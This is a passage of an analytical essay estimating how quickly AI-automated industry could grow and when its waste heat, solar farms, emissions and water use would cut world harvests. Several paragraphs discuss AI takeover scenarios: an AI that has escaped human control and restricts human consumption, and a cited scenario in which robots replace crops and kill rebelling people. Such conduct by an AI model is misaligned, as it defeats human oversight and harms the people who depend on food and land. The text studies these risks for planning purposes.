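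Under industrial expansion, the leaves would become available more gradually, as machines cleared one area after another. Suppose a hectare held three tonnes of green plants, by dry weight, when the machines arrived. If people could harvest the plants first, they would get about 240 kilograms of protein, enough for 11 people for a year. They could harvest each hectare only once, whereas alfalfa would keep growing back.

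Even after dead plants have lost their protein, microbes can turn them into biogas, which contains methane. Companies have already grown methane-eating bacteria on biogas. In their methane study, García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that the world could produce enough biogas to replace 26–37% of its natural gas, though much of the raw material would come from working farms.

### Why protein and calories need separate timetables

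The same factory can look fast or slow depending on whether the goal is protein or calories:

| | Calorie needs met after one year | Protein needs met after one year | Time to meet all protein needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane-fed microbes | 2% | 7–11% | 2.5–4.5 years |
| Hydrogen-fed microbes | 1–2% | 3–10% | 3–10 years |
| Leaf protein with sugar | 5% | – | – |
| Leaf protein alone | – | – | 1–2 years |

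The 60 grams of protein a person needs each day contain only about 240 kilocalories, or 11% of their energy needs. Microbial powder also contains fat and other substances that provide energy, so enough powder to meet everyone's protein needs would supply 19–31% of their calories, and the rest would have to come from other foods.

When people are short of energy, their bodies burn much of the protein they eat as fuel instead of using it to build and repair tissue. A protein factory that opened during a severe calorie shortage would in effect be an expensive source of calories. People with plenty of sugar but little else would have enough calories but too little protein and other nutrients. Siva and Anderson point out that engineers developed most methods of breaking down plant matter to make fuels and other products, usually without considering human nutrition.

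Grain supplies both calories and protein. Someone who lives on cereals eats about 600 grams a day, which at 10% protein provides the full 60 grams they need, although some of that protein is of lower quality. People would therefore need little extra protein while they still had enough grain, but they would need more as sugar replaced cereals.

If everyone got half of their calories from grain and half from sugar, each person would lack 30 grams of protein a day, which 46 grams of methane protein powder could supply. Allowing for waste, the world would need about 153 million tonnes of powder a year. Three waves of factories could make that much, but they would not all reach full output for about two years. If people also ate 94 grams of dried seaweed a day, its 9–18 grams of protein would reduce the shortage, and the factories could cover the rest after 13 to 18 months, when they would be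 supplying only 6–8% of the world's calories.

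## Estimating how fast an automated economy could grow

The timetables for scaling up emergency foods run from about five months to several years. Whether that is fast enough depends on how fast automated industry would grow, which nobody has yet observed. The two detailed estimates available both put the doubling time at about a year with today's technology. But the first doubling would probably take several years, because the economy now has few robots and makes little of the machinery needed to build more.

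### Why growth could speed up

A company that doubles its machines today also has to find people to run them. The workforce grows slowly, so owners have little reason to build factories much faster than they do now. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces what has worn out.

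If AI could do all physical and mental work, factories could build their own robot workers. Owners could then reinvest almost all their output, and each new factory would help build the next ones. Growth would compound even without new inventions. Its speed would depend on how long the whole system of mines, power plants, factories and robots took to copy itself.

### Dividing the value of factories by their output

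Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that time in two ways. They first compare the value of American factories with what those factories add to the economy each year. In 2022 manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (Davidson and Hadshar write billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in

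5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years.

This leaves out the cost of labour, which is roughly half of the total, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it. They also think better management by AI could make the doubling two to four times faster, so they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less. The calculation covers only manufacturing, but a growing economy would also need more power plants, which require more capital for each dollar of output.

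The other method asks how soon a robot would repay its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would earn

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar reasoning in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and estimate less than six months.

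Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, owners would have to recover the cost of each factory in one year, which would make this part of the price ten times higher. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times higher, and a robot that earns back its original price in five months would earn 4.8 times that price in two years. (They say six times, but 24 months divided by five is 4.8.) This points to a doubling time of one to two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI could replace the human planning and design work that may make up half of a robot's cost.

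They call the work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. It also isn't entirely consistent, since the main text puts the first doublings at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

Industry could also grow before there were many robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar think AI could roughly double the output of manual workers by directing them, then triple it by running firms better, and double it again as office workers moved into manual jobs. Together these steps would give a one-time increase of about tenfold in physical output. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted the last step, because many office workers might accept lower incomes rather than take manual jobs.

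### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from every other industry in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

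*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first post in Binder's technical series, explains the calculation. If nobody consumes anything, all output has three uses:

*output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital.*

In symbols,

*x = Ax + Dx + gKx,*

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* gives the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, *D* gives the replacements, *K* gives the capital each industry needs, and *g* is the yearly growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate that such an economy can sustain. The doubling time is then ln 2 ÷ *g*.

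For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for expansion. If each dollar of yearly output requires 90 cents of capital, the economy grows at a rate of 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56 a year, and output doubles in 15 months.

Binder gets similar results from the real tables. Each row below adds an assumption to the row above it, and the doubling times are in months.

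| | Today's working hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots make little difference to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 and a wage of $30 an hour, so a robot that worked around the clock would repay its cost in six weeks. Even if robots and computers cost ten times as much as he expects, an economy running day and night could double in about 18 months.

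Consumption affects the growth rate far more. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Owners competing for market share or military power might reinvest more. An AI that had taken control might let people consume very little, in which case the upper rows would be more accurate.

The main weakness of Binder's growth estimates is that they assume machines do all the work, and the tables can't show whether machines ever will. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The tables also describe American methods from 2017, although Binder found comparable growth rates for other rich countries.

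### The slow start

These doubling times apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. In the fastest-growing version, machinery would make up 17% of American output, up from 1% today, and basic metals almost 7%, up from 0.6%. Builders would first have to expand those industries, using the few machine tools and metal plants that exist now.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this build-out with 71 industry groups. He assumes full automation from the first day and looks for the investment plan with the fastest growth that doesn't let consumption fall below today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since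 every industry needs energy.

| | Years until utilities double | Years until they double again |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Day and night, no construction delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Day and night, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The second column shows the time since the start, so in each case the second doubling takes only about half as long as the first. By then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs, and growth approaches the speeds in the previous table.

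Spending more would not remove the delay. Binder finds that investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the machinery and metal industries can't expand any faster. Breaking up existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because much of that capital is housing, which can't be used to make robots.

Spending less would not prevent the expansion either. Binder illustrates this with a simpler model, in which investors put a fixed share of today's output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If *s* is that share, *k* is the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output and *g* is the automated sector's growth rate, total output doubles after

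(1 ÷ *g*) × ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *s*) years.

Suppose that automated capital grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and that the economy's capital is worth three years of output. Investing 13% of output in automation each year, about the share Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, would double the economy in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% would double it in 12.5 years. An automated sector could therefore start as a tiny part of the economy and still overtake the rest, while barely showing up in national statistics for most of that time.

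The model probably overestimates growth in some ways and underestimates it in others. Investors might need time to move their money, and the first automated building crews might be slow. But companies may already have built many robots and power plants by the time AI can do all the work, which would make growth faster.

### How much faster later doublings could be

Binder's one-year estimate assumes that robots would use the same methods as today's workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* drops that assumption but still relies on known technology. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. AI could run average factories more like the best ones. Engineers could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again, such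 as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. Binder estimates that all these changes together would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. He is more confident about removing offices than about the other changes.

Construction delays become more important at these speeds. Take an economy in which capital would grow at a rate *a* if new factories opened immediately. If they open after a delay *T*, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

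*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*).

If new capacity took six months to build, a doubling time of 14 months would lengthen to about 18, but one of four months would lengthen to more than seven. Making the machines ten times as productive would then shorten those seven months only to about two and a half. Even with those machines, the economy could double every month only if new capacity took less than six weeks to build.

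#### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots and other machines took half as much effort to build, they could multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are one to ten doublings for chemicals, two to ten for energy, and about three for the economy as a whole. They expect one to five for robots.

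The effect builds up quickly. In the table below, the first doublings take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every one, three or five doublings, depending on the scenario.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until output doubles every three months | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 | 64-fold |
| 5 | 7.5 | about 1,000-fold |

Under the middle assumption, industry would have to become 64 times larger before it could double in three months, which may be more than farmland and the climate could withstand. But Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made as of 2025. Ten doublings would bring that to about 100 million, so manufacturers could learn a great deal about making robots while industry as a whole had hardly grown. Learning would speed up the construction of power plants and mines far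 less, because so many already exist. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slow improvement in one essential kind of equipment could hold back everything else.

The evidence for the learning curves is also indirect. The figure for the whole economy comes from a study that measured research spending, not units produced. Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves over a billionfold increase in robots, up to the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. That gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second, but nobody has observed a learning curve over anything close to a billionfold increase.

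#### Flies, rats and solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar look at animals to find a more believable limit. At 29°C a fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. Among simpler organisms, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention duckweed, which doubles in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes.

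These examples prove that physics allows complex, self-copying things made of common elements to multiply within days or weeks, but they don't show that an industry could do so. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industry would have to extract its own materials and energy. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that fruit flies are weak and can't follow arbitrary instructions. However, biological speeds aren't a firm limit, because engineers can accept a short-term disadvantage to build equipment that is useful later, and evolution can't work that way.

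A solar-powered economy can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make an equal number of new ones, which takes about a year with today's designs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a much lighter system, meant to last one year instead of 25. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would collect the energy used to build it in about ten days. After counting factories, construction delays and transport, he finds that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

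The design depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. Building enough to supply about five times today's world power use would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though engineers might find substitutes. Binder estimated this speed only for energy, and he thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could be slower because their supply chains are longer. A one-month doubling time for the whole economy is therefore much more speculative than a one-year doubling time.

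### What robot makers can do now

Present growth is far slower. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that robot production doubles about every three years on average. The average hides large differences:

| | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
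| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has continued to rise in 2026, although counts differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a first-half figure that already exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry leader's claim of almost twice as many from China alone. With either count, we can infer little about automated industry from this growth so far. Denain and Rivière think most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes production as running ahead of proven demand.

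Even if robots became very useful, manufacturers would still need factories to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car factory could take six to ten months. Producing ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

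They would also need more high-precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about three million of one essential type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think that if demand began to surge at the end of 2027, manufacturers could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. They consider five to ten million humanoids a year plausible by then.

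Denain and Rivière's wartime comparisons support rapid but not instant growth. American fighter production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War and by 180% a year during it, which cut the doubling time from about three years to eight months. Yet building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. Judging by the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière expect a similar surge to let makers of arms, drones and wheeled robots double production every 10 to 16 months.

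Their estimate assumes that people run the factories and leaves out robots that build robots. Binder's build-out model reaches 20 million robots around the fourth year, so the two estimates are roughly compatible for the first few years. Nearly all the disagreement about speed is about later years.

### Objections to rapid growth

Many economists expect the last few human tasks to limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so output depends on the "weak links". In the January version of their model, AI speeds up growth for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. They warn that these figures are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had already taken over. In a March revision,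 they lowered their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers from at least five percentage points a year to at least three.

Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone could work on the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. This assumes people could learn the remaining task and would be in the right places to do it. But twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, enough to matter for farming even if growth then stopped.

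The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti count everything people buy, including services, while Binder counts physical production. An economy with too few doctors or babysitters could still cover land with factories, so physical tasks are the ones that matter here. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that some of them may remain too expensive to automate. If even one essential physical task were impossible to automate, Binder's growth would eventually stall.

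*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different weak link, the need for people to check AI's work. This need would restrain companies that wanted human supervision, but not an AI that had escaped human control. The paper also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Binder objects that such low estimates in effect assume AI will stay as it was in 2023.

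Other economists think the outcome depends on how quickly automation spreads. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

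Slow adoption is a weaker objection. Companies might take years to trust and install robots, but Binder argues that this would delay rapid growth without reducing its eventual speed. Governments could also restrict automation, but Binder expects that to be hard to sustain because any country that allowed it would soon become much richer and stronger than its rivals. His tables don't support this political prediction as they do his growth rates. A delay of several years would still be valuable to people preparing food supplies, whatever happened later.

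Raw materials would slow growth somewhat. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This would barely change the growth rate, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust it. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

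One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that the four hours of battery storage Binder had assumed for solar power was far too little, and Binder agreed. Another thought the most advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because few industries are as complex or have such long lead times. Binder is sceptical because chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy would need, but he has not studied the question in detail.

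### Four growth cases

The estimates suggest four doubling times to compare with the food timetables:

| Doubling time | What it assumes | Growth in one year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Robots use today's methods, and either solar and nuclear plants replace fossil fuels or people consume about half of output | 1.4-fold | 13 years |
| One year | Robots use today's methods day and night, mostly with fossil fuels, and owners reinvest nearly everything | 2-fold | 6.6 years |
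| Three months | Engineers have redesigned machines and factories beyond the best methods now known, and builders finish them within a few months | 16-fold | 20 months |
| One month | Light, short-lived solar panels supply the power, and machines can build robots, chips and factories within weeks | about 4,100-fold | under 7 months |

The two slower cases have the most evidence behind them, because they rest on records of what factories use and produce. The three-month case is a little faster than the four and a half months that Binder gets from his most favourable combination of known methods. The one-month case relies on his energy design and on the unproven assumption that every other industry could keep up. A reader of his third post suggested using machines built at one-fifth of normal size, which he calculated could double in about five weeks, though they would have to spend some of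 their time making full-sized goods.

All four doubling times describe growth after the build-out. An economy starting from today's factories would need several years to reach even the one-year doubling time, unless AI first invented much better ways of making things.

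## Estimating when industrial growth would cut harvests

At any growth rate, industry could take half the world's cropland well before its waste heat ruined the crops. Solar panels could cover that much land after energy use had doubled two or three times. Dangerous heating would take about seven doublings, and the ocean would delay the warming further. These are rough calculations from published physics, because nobody appears to have modelled how automated industry would affect farming.

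The severe nuclear winter case, in which crop output falls by about 90%, gives a sense of scale. García Martínez and colleagues take that figure from 2022 simulations by Xia and colleagues, in which the worst years came three to four years after the war. The severe case assumes 150 million tonnes of soot. With 47 million tonnes, output fell by up to half. With 5 million tonnes it fell by 7%, which would still be a bigger drop than any since FAO's records began in 1961. Industry would damage crops in other ways, so only the percentage losses are useful for comparison.

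### From a growth rate to a date

If a harmful quantity keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a dangerous level is

*time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting level).*

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, which is 6.6 for a 100-fold increase.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) writes the same formula as *t = k ÷ r*, where *r* is the yearly growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio. Dividing *k* by 0.69 gives the number of doublings.

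Errors in the threshold affect the estimate less than errors in the doubling time. If crops could tolerate twice as much as expected, harvests would fall just one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time changes the whole estimate proportionally.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith put world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. Spread over the whole surface of the Earth, that is

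20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square metres = 0.039 watts per square metre.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) also estimates waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, about 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match it after

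log₂(3.7 ÷ 0.039) = 6.6 doublings.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Waste heat would match that after 12.6 doublings.

| Level of waste heat | Watts per square metre | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect as doubled carbon dioxide | 3.7 | 94 | 6.6 |
| Enough for 6°C of warming | 20 | 520 | 9.0 |
| Enough for 12°C of warming | 42 | 1,070 | 10.1 |
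| Equal to absorbed sunlight | 238 | 6,060 | 12.6 |
| Enough to bring the average surface to 100°C | 431 | 11,000 | 13.4 |

The temperatures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula,

*warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1],*

where *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre and 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins. They chose 6°C because a modelling study found that rapid warming of that size might be enough to collapse global biodiversity. At 12°C, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals.

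Neither figure is a limit for crops. If each degree of warming cut harvests by an illustrative 6%, 3°C would cut them by 18% and a little over 8°C would halve them.

The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. It predicts 1.1°C from 3.7 watts per square metre, about the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, for which climate scientists usually expect about 3°C. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula against climate simulations of industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre, it gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44–0.54°C. If 3.7 watts per square metre caused 3°C of warming, waste heat would cause 6°C after about 7.6 doublings instead of nine.

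#### Published dates for overheating

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, as demand from AI data centres recently has, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their equations imply a starting temperature of about −18°C, which the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the real average of 15°C gives 62 years. They also assume that all of the world's energy use grows by 15% a year from the start, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

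*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that people would die long before the surface reached 100°C. By the formula above, growth of 15% a year would bring waste heat to 3.7 watts in 30 years.

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) considers much faster growth. He assumes that a superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year, and finds that waste heat would boil the oceans after about 26 years. He intends energy use to grow nine-tenths as fast as the economy, or 31.5% a year, but divides by 35% in the last step. The correct answer is 30 years. Growth of 35% a year is close to the slowest of the four growth cases, which has a doubling time of two years.

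In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman suggests that harvesting 5–10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would come close to the limit of sustainable energy use on the planet. At 5%, energy use would be more than 400 times today's. According to the interview's summary, waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around and will probably push industry into space. *The Industrial Explosion* says there is room for world energy use to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. There may be that much room for machines, but a thousandfold increase from fuel or nuclear power would warm the planet by more than 11°C even without feedbacks, so farming would suffer long before industry ran out of room.

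#### How the ocean slows the warming

Water takes a lot of heat to warm up. Raising a cubic metre by 1°C takes about 4.2 million joules, so heating the top 70 metres of the sea by 10°C in one year takes

70 × 4.2 million × 10 ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 93 watts

for every square metre of sea. That is about 2,400 times today's waste heat per square metre, and it doesn't include the heat that the warmer sea would lose to space. Industry that grew quickly enough could therefore reach a dangerous level of heat output while the climate was still fairly cool.

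A simple model shows how long the delay would last. It assumes that the Earth sheds 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which corresponds to 3°C from doubled carbon dioxide. The rest of the heat goes into the top 70 metres of the ocean, which covers 71% of the planet. If waste heat keeps doubling, then

*warming so far = waste heat ÷ (1.2 + 4.6 ÷ doubling time in years).*

| Doubling time | Warming when waste heat reaches 3.7 watts | Further time until 3°C |
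|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.1°C | 3 years |
| One year | 0.6°C | 2.2 years |
| Three months | 0.2°C | 12 months |
| One month | less than 0.1°C | 5.5 months |

When industry grows faster, the ocean delays the warming by more doublings but less time. If industry doubled every month, the ocean surface would have warmed by only about 4°C by the time industry's waste heat matched the sunlight Earth absorbs. A month later, it would have warmed by more than 8°C.

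Farms might have less protection than in this model, because land warms faster than water and most factories would be on land. If all their heat stayed over land, warming there would reach each threshold 1.8 doublings sooner. Winds would carry much of the heat out to sea, but crops near industrial regions would still suffer first. However, some heat would sink below 70 metres in the ocean over several years, which would lengthen the delay in the slower cases.

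#### Solar power and efficiency

Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from sunlight that the ground used to reflect and dark panels now absorb. Balbi and Lingam find that, with ideal panels, the extra heat would be about 30% of the power collected.

Real solar panels add heat when they absorb more sunlight than the land they cover. Suppose a field reflects 20% of sunlight, while the panels that replace it reflect 5% and turn 20% into electricity. The panels add 0.75 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with 2.5 watts from a fuel-burning plant that is 40% efficient. Switching from such plants to solar would delay each threshold by 1.7 doublings.

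More efficient machines would also help, but each improvement would only delay the problem. If industry learned to make the same goods with a tenth of the energy, its output could double about 3.3 times before energy use returned to its earlier level. In the one-year case, that would take 40 months.

### Greenhouse gases

Carbon dioxide builds up, so the harmful quantity is the total amount of carbon burned, not the yearly rate. People now burn about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Doubling the concentration in the air from today's 425 parts per million would take roughly 900 billion tonnes, if the sea and the plants on land had no time to absorb much of it. After *n* doublings, the total burned is

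*10 billion tonnes × (doubling time in years ÷ 0.69) × (2ⁿ − 1).*

If fossil fuel use grew as fast as industry, carbon dioxide in the air would double after ten years with a two-year doubling time and after six years with a one-year doubling time. Waste heat would take longer to have the same effect. With a three-month doubling time, waste heat would reach that point first, after 20 months rather than 24, because faster-growing industry would have less time to add carbon to the air. The two effects also add together. After six years with a one-year doubling time, waste heat would add 2.5 watts per square metre to the effect of the carbon dioxide.

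Fossil fuels would last long enough for industrial growth to cut harvests. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 639,000 exajoules of coal, oil and gas resources, nine-tenths of it coal. (Their table gives yearly gas production as 48 exajoules, but the volumes in the same table imply 148.) Even if consumption doubled every year, these resources would last nearly ten years. Naudé cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to about 2,000 parts per million and warm the planet by 4–10°C.

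The ocean would delay this warming too. Unlike waste heat, extra carbon dioxide also helps some crops grow, which would offset part of the damage.

The first stage of an industrial expansion might well rely on fossil fuels. In *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, the journalist Delaney Nolan (2025) describes three new gas plants, expected to run for 30 years, for a Meta data centre that will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice as much as New Orleans on its hottest days. Nolan also reports that the electricity data centres use is about 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average. Today the danger comes almost entirely from the fuel's emissions, rather than from the heat of the machines, which the article's subtitle warns about. The data centre's own heat would be about 0.01% of the heat released by the world's energy use.

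### Land

Solar panels could take up far more land than factories. Naudé repeats an estimate that an economy powered entirely by renewables and growing by 1.8% a year would need solar panels on every square metre of land after 250–300 years. By then the economy would use 86 to 211 times as much energy as today. By this estimate, panels would fill all land after energy use doubled 6.4 to 7.7 times, even if growth were faster.

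Crops grow on only about a tenth of that land. If builders put panels on farmland first, they would cover half of it when energy use was just four to eleven times today's, or after

log₂(4.3) = 2.1 to log₂(10.6) = 3.4 doublings.

Panels spread evenly over all land would cover half the cropland after 5.4 to 6.7 doublings. Even in that case, farmers would lose their fields by the time waste heat reached its first threshold. The ocean would not delay this loss, because a field stops producing food as soon as machines clear it.

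Builders might prefer deserts, which get more sun and have few owners to buy out, although farmland is flat and usually has roads and power lines nearby. Industry could also use nuclear power instead of solar. Nuclear plants need little land, but all the energy they release becomes new heat, so they would protect fields while warming the climate. Only industry in space would avoid both using farmland and heating the Earth.

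#### When panels earn more than crops

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, solar panels replace crops because they pay better. Humanoid robots become common in 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. As they take over the economy, share prices stop depending on how well people live. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. Some people rebel, and robots kill them as pests.

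It is economically plausible that solar panels could replace crops on farmland. Ten tonnes of maize, a good crop from one hectare, would sell for about $1,850 at current American prices. Solar panels producing an average of 15 watts per square metre would generate about 1,300 megawatt-hours per hectare each year, worth $39,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Panels cost much more to install than maize does to sow, so the difference in profit is far smaller than the difference in revenue. There is also too little demand for electricity at present to make covering most farmland worthwhile.

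Higher food prices would protect some farms. Maize would have to sell for about $3.90 a kilogram, or $2.40 for a day's calories, to earn as much as the panels. Most people could pay that today, but the poorest could not. Many more would be unable to pay if robots had taken their jobs and governments had not replaced their wages. People's incomes may therefore matter as much as the amount of land left.

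#### Doubts about the scenario

The scenario's early dates for robots already look too optimistic. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that robots might make up 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities, or 20 million robots for every billion people. Manufacturers shipped only tens of thousands in the first half of 2026. But a later start would not prevent the outcome.

Levin's objection that people would fight back is strongest for land, because they would see the panels coming. Farmers own the fields, and governments could forbid their sale. But Shulman and Binder expect competition between countries to make such bans hard to keep. Critics can most reasonably question Critch and Tsimerman's assumption that people will already have lost most of their political power when the fields start to disappear.

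The land figures also fit Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take few resources. If industry left all cropland alone, it would run out of land 0.15 doublings sooner, about eight weeks in the one-year case and five days in the one-month case. Preserving the climate would constrain industry more, since it would have to stop expanding on Earth or release much less heat. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt says that even a small sacrifice might be too much for a very impatient AI, or for several AIs in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down. Critch and Tsimerman's economy of competing robots resembles such a race.

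### Water and farm supplies

Industry could also take the water that farmers use for irrigation. Many power plants and data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which uses about 13 cubic kilometres a year for each terawatt of heat. If all of today's waste heat left that way, it would evaporate about 260 cubic kilometres a year. Farmers withdraw roughly 2,800, so industry would need as much as they do after

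log₂(2,800 ÷ 260) = 3.4 doublings.

This overstates the threat to the world as a whole. Cars and buildings don't get rid of their heat by evaporating fresh water, and factories could cool with seawater or air instead. But shortages could begin much earlier where an industrial plant and a farm share a river or aquifer. Farmers would notice within a season, or after several years if they could pump more groundwater in the meantime.

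Rain-fed crops would survive the loss of irrigation. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that losing irrigation, synthetic fertiliser, pesticides and machinery all at once would cut yields by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for maize. Losing irrigation alone would therefore do less damage on average, though it could ruin farming in dry regions.

The estimates also cover the risk that industry could outbid farmers for fuel, chemicals and machines while leaving the fields untouched. Even if the world lost a third to a half of its staple crops this way, it would still have plenty of green land, so governments might notice the problem late.

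### Polluted air

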